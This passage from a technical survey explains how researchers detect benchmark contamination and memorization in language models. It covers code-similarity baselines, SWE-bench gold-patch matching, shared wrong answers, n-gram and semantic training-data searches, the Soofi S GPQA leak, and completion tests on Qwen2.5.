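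The rewrites shared no more with the originals than independently written programs did. For each project, one of the researchers wrote an implementation by hand from a specification, without copying from the original. These control programs shared 54% of the original's imports, the same as the rewrites. On a larger set of fingerprint facts, the controls shared 50% and the rewrites 45%. Programs that do the same job often need similar code. A face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same image-processing libraries whoever writes it.

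The AUC measures how well a signal separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Imports had an AUC of 0.45 and fingerprint facts 0.40, so neither separated rewrites from controls better than chance. With only six controls, the uncertainty is large, and both confidence intervals include 0.5.

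The controls' author had also read the original projects, and extended the controls after seeing the first results. The 54% is therefore not a coincidence rate for programmers who have never seen the original, and it may be too high. The comparison still shows that unrelated code is the wrong baseline, because using it means treating matches that the task itself requires as coming from the original.

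Moumoula and colleagues also found that a single output doesn't reliably show what a model usually writes. Three runs of the same Claude model on the same project, with the same instructions, produced outputs that were 48%, 2% and 39% similar to the original. Estimating how often a model matches a reference therefore requires many outputs.

### SWE-bench submissions and gold patches

The largest comparison for benchmarks of real software repairs comes from the SWE-bench team. In November 2025, it measured how often submitted repairs contained the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The team's script ignores files that the gold patch doesn't edit and removes comments, even though they are often the most distinctive part of a patch. It then checks whether every hunk of the gold patch (a block of changed lines with the unchanged lines around it) appears verbatim in the submission.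 Unlike JPlag, the script requires names to match.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average exact-match rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.7% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 4% | 11.2% |
| SWE-bench (full set) | 2,294 | 2.45% | 4.05% |

The figures for Verified exclude one outlier. Different systems entered each benchmark, so differences between rows may come from the systems as well as the tasks.

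These rates mix coincidence with possible recall. The gold patches come from public repositories, and the team had no comparison group of models that had certainly not seen them. If a share e of the tasks was in a model's training data, its match rate is:

match rate = e × P(match | seen) + (1 − e) × P(match | not seen)

Many combinations of exposure and match rates can produce an overall match rate of 6.7%. If exposure makes no difference, the coincidence rate is 6.7% and a match is no evidence of exposure. If the model has seen half of the tasks and matches 11.4% of those but only 2% of the others, a match has a likelihood ratio of 5.7 in favor of exposure.

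As long as exposure doesn't make a match less likely, the observed rate means that the average coincidence rate for these systems on Verified is at most 6.7%. The rate for a single task could be very different, because most competent programmers might write the same one-line repair, while no two would write the same fifty lines.

The team decided to ask for an explanation whenever a submission's exact-match rate exceeds 20%, which on Verified means more than 100 matches. A system with the average 34 matches could reproduce another 60 gold patches from memory and stay under the threshold, so the rule catches only large-scale copying.

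The outlier was a submission called Honeycomb, which matched 78.7% of the gold patches on Verified. This was far more than the share of tasks it had solved, although a correct copy of a gold patch should normally solve its task. The team found that the uploaded file contained 2,236 predictions instead of 500, apparently because someone had submitted a file meant for the full benchmark. Only 16 of the predictions for the 500 Verified tasks matched, or 3.2%. The team's most plausible explanation for the other 1,736 predictions is that someone had accidentally included the gold patches or near copies of them. Honeycomb's separate submission to the full benchmark had a match rate of 1.7%. The 78.7% rate was therefore good evidence of copying, but the copying probably happened when someone prepared the file, not when the model generated its patches.

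### Clones without a baseline

In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) inferred memorization directly from matches with reference solutions. They had five models write 20 solutions to each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions, and searched the results for clones of the reference solutions. A Type 1 clone differs from the reference only in layout and comments. Type 2 also allows different names and literal values, and Type 3 also allows some different statements. Counting all three types, GPT-3.5 produced clones for 32 problems (19.5%) and CodeGen-2.5 for up to 21 (12.8%). No other model exceeded eight on the original prompts. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that the training data of GPT-3.5 and CodeGen-2.5 was contaminated with HumanEval.

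Those two models also solved the most problems. Within ten attempts, GPT-3.5 solved 55% and CodeGen-2.5 about 40%, while none of the other three solved more than 24%. A model that solves more problems has more chances to write the canonical answer, so it will produce more clones even if it has never seen the benchmark.

StarCoder, one of the weaker models, is a rough baseline because a search of its training data found no copy of HumanEval. It still produced clones for eight problems, and it solved about 22% of the benchmark within ten attempts. GPT-3.5 had four times as many clones, but it also solved more problems, so the difference is much smaller per 100 solved problems, at about 36 clones for GPT-3.5 and 22 for StarCoder. This comparison is crude because a clone need not pass the tests and the two models solved different problems. The remaining gap could come from contamination or from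 GPT-3.5's greater skill.

Siddiq and colleagues also corrected spelling, formatting and other faults in the prompts and ran the models again. The new wording was not in the training data, so they expected it to help reveal contamination. They report that the modified prompts produced no more clones than the originals, but their counts for GPT-3.5 rose from 32 to 42. Its success rate within ten attempts also rose, from 55% to 64%, which suggests that clearer prompts led to more correct answers and so to more canonical ones. StarCoder produced Type-1 clones for two of the modified problems, and GPT-3.5 did so for three. Because the edits were light, a model could still have recalled a stored solution, so the rise doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was free of contamination. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, such as adding up an array, may have only one natural solution.

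A larger study of Java code has the same gap. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening line and description of 6,917 methods (functions that belong to a class) from repositories with restrictive licences. They collected five versions of each and treated an average JPlag similarity above 0.7 as potential plagiarism. Only 1.48% of the methods exceeded that threshold. When the prompt also included the rest of the class, the share rose to 9.73%.

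The added code may have helped GPT-4 recall the original, but it also showed which helper functions, data structures and conventions to use. That information would also help a programmer who had never seen the method. Determining how much of the 9.73% is coincidence would require solutions from such programmers, or from models that were certainly not trained on the repositories.

In a more informative example from the study, GPT-4 received only the opening line and a vague description of a method called minimumBribes, and it produced the same algorithm and message, "Too chaotic". Neither the name nor the description contains that message, so the model almost certainly learned it somewhere. But the method appears to solve a programming exercise, and the model could have learned the message from the exercise itself or from another solution to it.

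### Contest mathematics

A mathematics contest held after a model was trained isn't always a clean test of that model. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, found that versions of some problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) were online before the contest. Problem writers can arrive at the same idea independently, just as solvers can. A model may therefore have learned the solution method from an older version, even if the contest problem uses different numbers.

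Final answers on the AIME can't settle whether a model saw the problems in training. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so all correct solvers write the same thing, and an independent solver matches them as often as it solves the problem. If a model would solve a problem 90% of the time without help, a correct answer is at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely with contamination as without it. If it would solve the problem only 5% of the time, this likelihood ratio could be as high as 20. An evaluator can't use the second figure without first knowing the model's ability, which the contest was supposed to measure.

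Shared wrong answers can be more revealing than shared correct ones, because each problem has 999 possible wrong answers and two solvers who make unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same one.

### Shared wrong answers

Investigators of exam copying have long relied on shared wrong answers. Two students who both know the material will agree on most questions because they are both right, so their shared correct answers are weak evidence of copying. If they also repeatedly choose the same wrong options, copying becomes a more likely explanation.

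The calculation is again a likelihood ratio. If a copier always reproduces a neighbour's answer, the ratio is 1 divided by the probability that an honest student would choose that answer. The table compares two multiple-choice questions with four options each. On the easy one, 90% of honest students are right and the other 10% are spread evenly over the three wrong options. On the hard one, 30% are right and 56% choose the same tempting wrong option.

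| Answer that both students gave | Chance for an honest student | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, correct | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Easy question, one of the wrong options | 0.033 | 30 |
| Hard question, correct | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Hard question, the tempting wrong option | 0.56 | 1.8 |

On the easy question, the shared error is much stronger evidence of contamination than the shared correct answer. On the hard question, the shared correct answer is stronger evidence, because the tempting mistake is more common. A shared answer is stronger evidence when fewer independent solvers give it, and wrong answers are usually rarer than right ones.

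When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

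An investigator who assumed random errors would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. Given that both answers are wrong, a shared error on HELM would seem to have a likelihood ratio of 3 (1 divided by one third), but the measured rate gives only 1.7 (1 divided by 0.6). Multiplying the ratios over ten shared errors gives about 59,000 if errors are assumed to be random and 165 with the measured rate. Even 165 is too high if the ten errors have a common cause.

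Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A baseline taken from weak models will therefore underestimate how often strong models make the same mistake by coincidence.

Other tests show the same tendency. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 models had answered incorrectly. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between about 23% and 100%, so on some questions every model chose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the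 same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

None of these comparisons ruled out exposure to the same material. Models train on overlapping parts of the web, so two of them may have learned a false claim from the same page, or even seen the same test question. They may also share a misconception that the question was written to exploit. If the answer key is wrong, two capable models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong, which may partly explain why accurate models agree more in their "errors".

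A leaked answer key mostly leads to correct answers. Shared errors are direct evidence of a leak only when models reproduce a mistake in the key and models not exposed to the key rarely give the same wrong answer.

Extreme agreement can still reveal a connection between two models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed about 22% of the 14,042 questions, or some 3,100. They chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, disagreeing on about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. The ordinary correlation between models, 60%, is far too low to explain this, so the two almost certainly have a common origin, such as the same underlying model. Their agreement is not evidence, however, that either had seen the test.

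## Searching training data for overlapping text

An auditor can search a model's training data for the test itself, but outsiders rarely have access to that data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models had no public figures on how much of their test data was also in their training data, and that third parties could not measure this. Published searches therefore come mostly from developers who check their own models and researchers who study open ones.

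### The n-gram search step by step

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A typical search has six steps:

1. Normalize the benchmark and the training data, for example by removing punctuation and capital letters.
2. Cut each benchmark item into all its overlapping n-grams.
3. Look up each n-gram in the training data.
4. Score the item by the share of its words that lie inside at least one n-gram found there.
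5. Flag the item if the score exceeds a threshold.
6. Compare the model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged items.

Suppose the reference solution to a coding problem is this five-line function:

```
def add(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item
    return total
```

Normalization turns it into "def add items total 0 for item in items total item return total". These 13 words contain six 8-grams and one 13-gram. Suppose the training data contains an unrelated function that begins with "def mean(items)", adds up the items in the same way and ends by dividing the total by the number of items. Eleven consecutive words match, so an 8-gram search gives a score of 11/13, or 85%, for boilerplate. A 13-gram search finds nothing. But if a website had copied the benchmark's function and renamed "items" to "numbers" and "item" to "n", the longest shared run would be three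 words, and both searches would miss the copy.

The question "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" and its answer, 1989, have nine words together. A quiz page that lists the question without the answer gives an 8-gram score of 8/9, or 89%. An encyclopedia's sentence "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" scores zero, although it contains the answer. A 13-gram search can't match this item at all, unless the tool compares short items as a whole. Searching for the answer alone isn't useful either, because "1989" would flag every text that mentions the year.

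Many searches don't look for the answer. Hugging Face's *smollm3 evaluation datasets* lists benchmarks to remove from the later training data of a small open model, and for most of them it specifies the column that holds the question or problem. A page with only the solution would pass such a filter.

### Settings that developers use

Developers have chosen very different settings. The table combines the settings in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) with those for earlier models, which Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues surveyed in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024).

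| Model | Text compared | When an item counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark | Any match |
| PaLM | 8 tokens | More than 70% of its n-grams match |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | Any of three random samples matches |
| Llama 2 | At least 10 tokens, with up to four mismatches | Matching share of tokens exceeds a fixed limit |
| Llama 3 | 8 tokens | Matching share of tokens exceeds a limit set for each benchmark |

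GPT-4's method takes little compute but easily misses partial copies. If one fifth of a long item is in the training data, three random samples will all miss it at least half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The 13-gram check is still in use. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic problems shared a 13-gram with the training data, because both came from the same pool of problems and the team's script hadn't checked that source. Removing the flagged problems changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the model version. The paper attributes this variation to memorization. However, programs generate such problems from templates, so two different problems may share 13 consecutive words.

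*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a two-phase search. The tool first checks the text at spaced intervals to save time, then examines the text around each match to calculate a score. The developers tuned that score by reading examples. They concentrated on a late stage called midtraining because they reasoned that models memorize most near the end of training, although Magar and Schwartz found that test items seen early also had a large effect on scores. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning, a later stage. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

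### Choosing n by its effect on scores

Small changes in n can greatly change how many documents a search flags. In one test in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), a search flagged 3.48% of training documents at n = 9, 1.32% at n = 10 and 0.54% at n = 11. These counts can't show which setting is best, because nobody knows which documents are contaminated.

Singh and colleagues judge settings by their effect on scores instead. Their method, ConTAM, calculates an estimated performance gain:

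estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on unflagged items

For each threshold, ConTAM computes the gain, which is the model's score on all items minus its score on the unflagged ones. It divides the gain by its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N is the number of unflagged items, and picks the threshold with the highest ratio. Suppose a model solves 60% of 1,000 items, but only 55% of the 700 that a threshold leaves unflagged. The gain is 5 points, the standard error about 1.9 points and the ratio 2.7. If another threshold leaves only 200 items unflagged, again with 55% solved, the ratio is 1.4. When two thresholds give the same gain, ConTAM therefore favors the one that flags fewer items.

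The study covered 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. An n-gram length of 8, the smallest tried, worked best in almost every case. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had some overlap at n = 8 but only 33.8% did at n = 10, and including the additional items increased the estimated gain. Ignoring n-grams that occurred only once in the training data also led to missed contamination.

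The best of the four scores counted only the longest matching run in each item. It showed a significant gain for 54 pairs of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for scores that add up all matches. With those scores, an item can score high because of short fragments in unrelated documents, such as "to make every square inch of the". The best thresholds for the longest match were still low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best threshold was 10 to 12% of the item.

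For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain from contamination was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated this effect.

These estimated gains are reliable only if flagged and unflagged items are otherwise alike. Code or phrasing that is common on the web is more likely to match, but it is also easier for a model to produce because the model has had more chances to learn it from legitimate sources. Because ConTAM picks the threshold with the clearest gap in scores, it may pick one that separates easy items from hard ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe their analysis as correlational. The bias can also go the other way, since longer items have more n-grams that might match and may be harder. In their survey, GPT-3's estimated gains range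 from −9.8 to 7 points, where a negative value means the model did better on the unflagged items.

ConTAM also treats overlap that doesn't affect scores as a false positive. For Llama 3, the search flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but the overlap had virtually no effect on performance. The model may still have trained on those questions, so a setting that estimates score inflation well isn't necessarily a good test of whether the model saw the questions in training.

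### Solutions to MBPP and HumanEval in open code

Researchers can check whether flagged items are simply easier by giving them to a model trained on other data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) for HumanEval and the 500 test problems of MBPP, another benchmark of short Python functions. They searched two open collections, the Pile and the Stack, for code resembling the reference solutions.

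Their search compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. For each solution, they kept the 500 closest programs and compared their structure with the solution's using Dolos, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout. The final similarity was the higher of the two scores. Each measure caught copies that the other missed. A commented-out copy scored 91 out of 100 on edit similarity and 0 on structure, while a function with different names scored 79 on edit similarity and 93 on structure.

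The table shows how accuracy changed when Riddell and colleagues removed every problem with a score of 100.

| Benchmark | Model and training data | Problems removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | StarCoderBase 15.5B, the Stack | 20.8% | 41.6% | 33.8% |
| MBPP | Pythia 12B, the Pile | 3.6% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| MBPP | CodeGen-NL 16B, the Pile | 3.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
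| HumanEval | StarCoderBase 15.5B, the Stack | 18.9% | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| HumanEval | Pythia 12B, the Pile | 12.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| HumanEval | CodeGen-NL 16B, the Pile | 12.2% | 14.6% | 8.3% |

The Stack's makers had already filtered it for exact text from both benchmarks.

StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in the Stack and 33.8% of the others. The 104 were not easier for CodeGen-NL, which solved 11.5% of them and about 22% of the others. CodeGen-NL was trained on the Pile, which had a perfect match for only two of the 104. This is good evidence that the matching code helped StarCoderBase. The same comparison doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also had one in the Stack.

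The help may have come from somewhere other than a leaked benchmark, because the search was for solutions rather than questions, and ordinary projects contain many of the same short functions. Code with a perfect similarity score may also do something different. For example, one reference solution counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more, and Dolos gave a score of 100 to a function that counts those that are zero or less. These results are therefore compatible with the earlier search that found no copy of HumanEval in StarCoder's training data. But they make StarCoder a less clean baseline for the comparison of clones, since its training data included equivalent code for some of the problems.

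### Paraphrases and semantic duplicates

Rewording a question breaks up its n-grams, so the rephrased test items in the experiment by Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), mentioned at the start, got past the filters. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words. Its developers manually checked 36 benchmark items that only this search had flagged. They classify one match as semantic contamination, but it explains that charges in a direct current flow in one direction, and any physics textbook might contain a similar sentence.

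Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model to solve it. They searched about 260 gigabytes of text, which included a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its post-training data. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, they took the 100 closest texts from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

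They then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found. The table shows what share each filter removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character samples | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The proportion of test items with a duplicate is less certain than these low removal rates. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, a test item with 500 candidates could have more than 25 false matches. A second, stronger model reviewed the accepted pairs. But even if only 0.5% of non-duplicates passed both judges, and the errors were independent, an item with no real duplicates would still have a 92% chance of at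 least one false match.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad enough to include training items that pose a more general problem than the test item. One of the MBPP duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, which is a standard exercise. In a low-entropy domain, a search by meaning will find the legitimate material that anyone would use to learn the task. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a verbatim copy of a factual question should count as contamination, but other statements of the same fact should not.

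The usual comparison of scores on items flagged as overlapping with training data and on unflagged items can miss gains from duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems based on stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen, so the comparison would have shown no gap. Training on texts that were only similar to MuSR items barely changed accuracy. Part of the gain from duplicates may have come from the worked solutions in the training examples, which a stronger model had written.

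### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, this kind of contamination was found in Soofi S, an open German-English model released by a German research consortium. Its training data included QA-base, a collection that was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirm in their revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, that QA-base also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in English and in machine-translated German. These included questions from GPQA Diamond, the subset on which the consortium had reported scores.

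GPQA got into the training data because the consortium's program selected data named "train". GPQA has no practice questions, and the Hugging Face website lists its entire test set under that default name. Three other benchmarks got in the same way, but the consortium had not reported scores on them.

Members of the public found the problem by reading the published dataset. It had not been apparent from the scores. During the later training stage that included QA-base, Soofi S's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. This 11.1-point rise looked normal beside gains of 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that stage.

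Nobody has measured how much of the rise came from the leaked questions, which would require a training run without them. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the original results put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, on GPQA Diamond. Soofi S was only 1.1 points ahead on the science part of MMLU and 0.2 behind on the harder MMLU-Pro. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error of the 9.6-point lead is about 5 points if the models' errors are unrelated. The two models also had different training data.

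The consortium removed GPQA from its results and addressed the cause by checking each dataset against a list of permitted parts. It also now screens its final training data for n-gram overlap with its benchmarks. That screen alone would probably have missed many of the paraphrased questions, and an English n-gram search can't find questions translated into German.

### Availability and use

The most direct evidence of exposure is a verbatim copy of a question and its answer in a model's training data. Many searches provide weaker evidence. *AgentSeal* audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It found text from the gold patches of 234 tasks (32%) in repositories other than the original. The audit did not establish when those copies appeared, and some may come from projects that collected the patches after the benchmark's release. Only 12 tasks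 (1.6%) matched the audit's own index of training text. The 32% measures how many tasks have answer text publicly available elsewhere, and the 1.6% is not specific to any one model's training data.

Published training data can also differ from the data the model was trained on. In its first stage, Soofi S was trained on about 20 trillion tokens from a pool of 23 trillion, so it may not have been trained on a given document in the pool. A search may also find nothing because it covered too little of the data. If a question occurs once in Olmo 3's pretraining data, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of containing it. Even with 100 independent copies, the chance of finding at least one is only 63%.

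A model may also fail to use text that was in its training data. Riddell and colleagues describe an MBPP problem that asks for the closest number smaller than n. The reference solution is n − 1, and similar code appeared at least ten times in the Stack, yet StarCoderBase got the problem wrong. Its training data contained the code, but perhaps never next to a question that the code would answer. Searching the training data can't show whether a model has stored an answer or connected it to the question. Finding that out requires tests on the model itself.

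## Completion tests and matched controls

Partial-prompt completion tests for contamination without access to the training data. The tester gives the model the first half of a question, and if the model writes out the second half word for word, it has probably seen the question before. A good solver can derive the answer to a mathematics problem, but can rarely guess the names, numbers and order of clauses in the half it hasn't read.

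The auditor cuts each problem after a fixed share of its text, often 60%, and gives the model the first part without the usual chat formatting. The model continues by greedy decoding, which means that it takes the most probable token at each step. The auditor then compares the continuation with the real remainder. An exact match requires the continuation to begin with the whole remainder. ROUGE-L is more lenient and uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the auditor first trims the continuation to the length of the remainder, the score is:

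ROUGE-L = words in the longest common subsequence / words in the remainder

One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The remaining nine words are "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" A continuation with 3^12 in place of 2^24 would fail the exact-match test but score 8/9, or 0.89, on ROUGE-L, although it poses a different problem.

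### Qwen2.5 and random rewards

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave this opening to Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen completed the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors. The table shows how often three models completed a problem exactly when given its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
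|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets are newer than the models. The two AIME rows are the fairest comparison because they come from the same contest in consecutive years. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 older problems and none of the newer ones. If both years were equally easy to complete, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

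Completing a question is evidence that the model saw the question, but it may not have seen the answer, since many web pages print the question without a solution. Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 2.4%. They suspect that the training data also included worked solutions, because Qwen's continuations contained coherent reasoning. But a model that has recalled the question can then solve it, so these figures don't show whether it recalled the answer or derived it.

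The finding cast doubt on results about reinforcement learning (here, training a model by rewarding correct answers). Much of that research used Qwen2.5, and some studies reported that even random rewards improved its mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse.

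To test the method on problems that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions of 5 and 10 steps. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. However, the new test differs from MATH-500 in other ways too, because the problems are pure arithmetic with long decimal answers and the reward gave partial credit for near misses.

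Wu and colleagues also propose a mechanism. The training algorithm pulls a token's probability back when an update moves it more than 20% up or down. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and under random rewards the corrections for increases and decreases roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm corrects only decreases and the token tends to become even more likely. Random rewards would then bring out memorized answers, but also any other strong habit. The researchers who first reported the gains attributed them to one such habit, Qwen's tendency to reason in code.

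*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) provides more direct evidence by repeating the completion test before and after training with random rewards. On MATH-500, the model became better at completing the problems it solved only after training. It showed no such improvement on LiveMathBench, where the small gain in accuracy came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the training improved recall on the older benchmark and little more than answer format on the newer one.

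The debate isn't settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that researchers have found contamination only in Qwen's test sets, and that its own training problems were probably clean. But a model trained on clean problems can still get an inflated score on a contaminated test. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models, and some gains also appeared outside the Qwen family. But it concludes that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

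### How often the completion test errs

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured the error rates of partial-prompt completion on seven open models: two each from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, and Olmo 3 7B. The true negatives, problems the models shouldn't have seen, were the 60 from AIME 2025 and 2026. Anand also reports AIME 2026 separately because it is later than all seven models, while AIME 2025 is later than only four and has the online precedents mentioned earlier.

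Anand flagged a problem when ROUGE-L reached 0.75. On MATH-500, with a 60% prefix, the flag rate depended heavily on how many words were left to complete:

| Model | Up to 8 words | 9–14 | 15–24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |

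Depending on the model, 49% to 73% of all flags came from cases where eight words or fewer were left to complete. In MATH-500, 36% of problems have that few words left after the first 60% of the text, and 73% do after the first 80%.

On the true negatives, exact match produced no false positives at prefixes of 40% and 60%, while ROUGE-L wrongly flagged 2.1% of cases at 60%. With an 80% prefix, the false-positive rate was 8.6% for exact match and 13.1% for ROUGE-L. Exact match still flagged 6.2% of cases on AIME 2026 alone, so earlier versions of the 2025 problems can't explain the errors. AIME problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% prefix may leave only those words for the model to complete.

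Anand's upper limit of 0.9% for the zero at 60% is too low because it treats the 420 combinations of model and problem as independent. An ending that one model can predict is often predictable to the others too. If all seven models always agreed, there would be only 60 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 6%. Even that is far below the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Anand considers their exact-match result consistent with the audit.

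Anand registered four hypotheses before the main experiment. The one that failed was that stock phrases shared by many problems would explain at least 30% of the flags. One such phrase, "Express your answer as a common fraction", occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data. Anand tested the hypothesis by comparing each continuation with the remainders of other problems of similar length, which a stock phrase should match equally well. Stock phrases explained only 21% of the 384 flags. Anand concludes that in most other cases with short remainders, the ending was predictable from the problem itself, for instance because it restated a quantity the problem had already defined.

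If the problem itself is predictable, other models should complete it too. Anand therefore counted a flag as specific to a model only if the median ROUGE-L of models from other families was below 0.5. With a 60% prefix, this reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. The filtered Qwen2.5 share stayed between 9.8% and 12.0% at all three prefix lengths, which would be surprising if it came from predictable endings. The true share may be higher, because the method also discards any problem that several families have memorized, and four of the five models used to check Qwen2.5 were Qwen models or derived from one.

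The test also seems to miss a lot of exposure. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly in Wu and colleagues' test, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B completed only 2.6% in Anand's. The later training may have suppressed word-for-word recall without removing the score gain from exposure, though neither study tested this.

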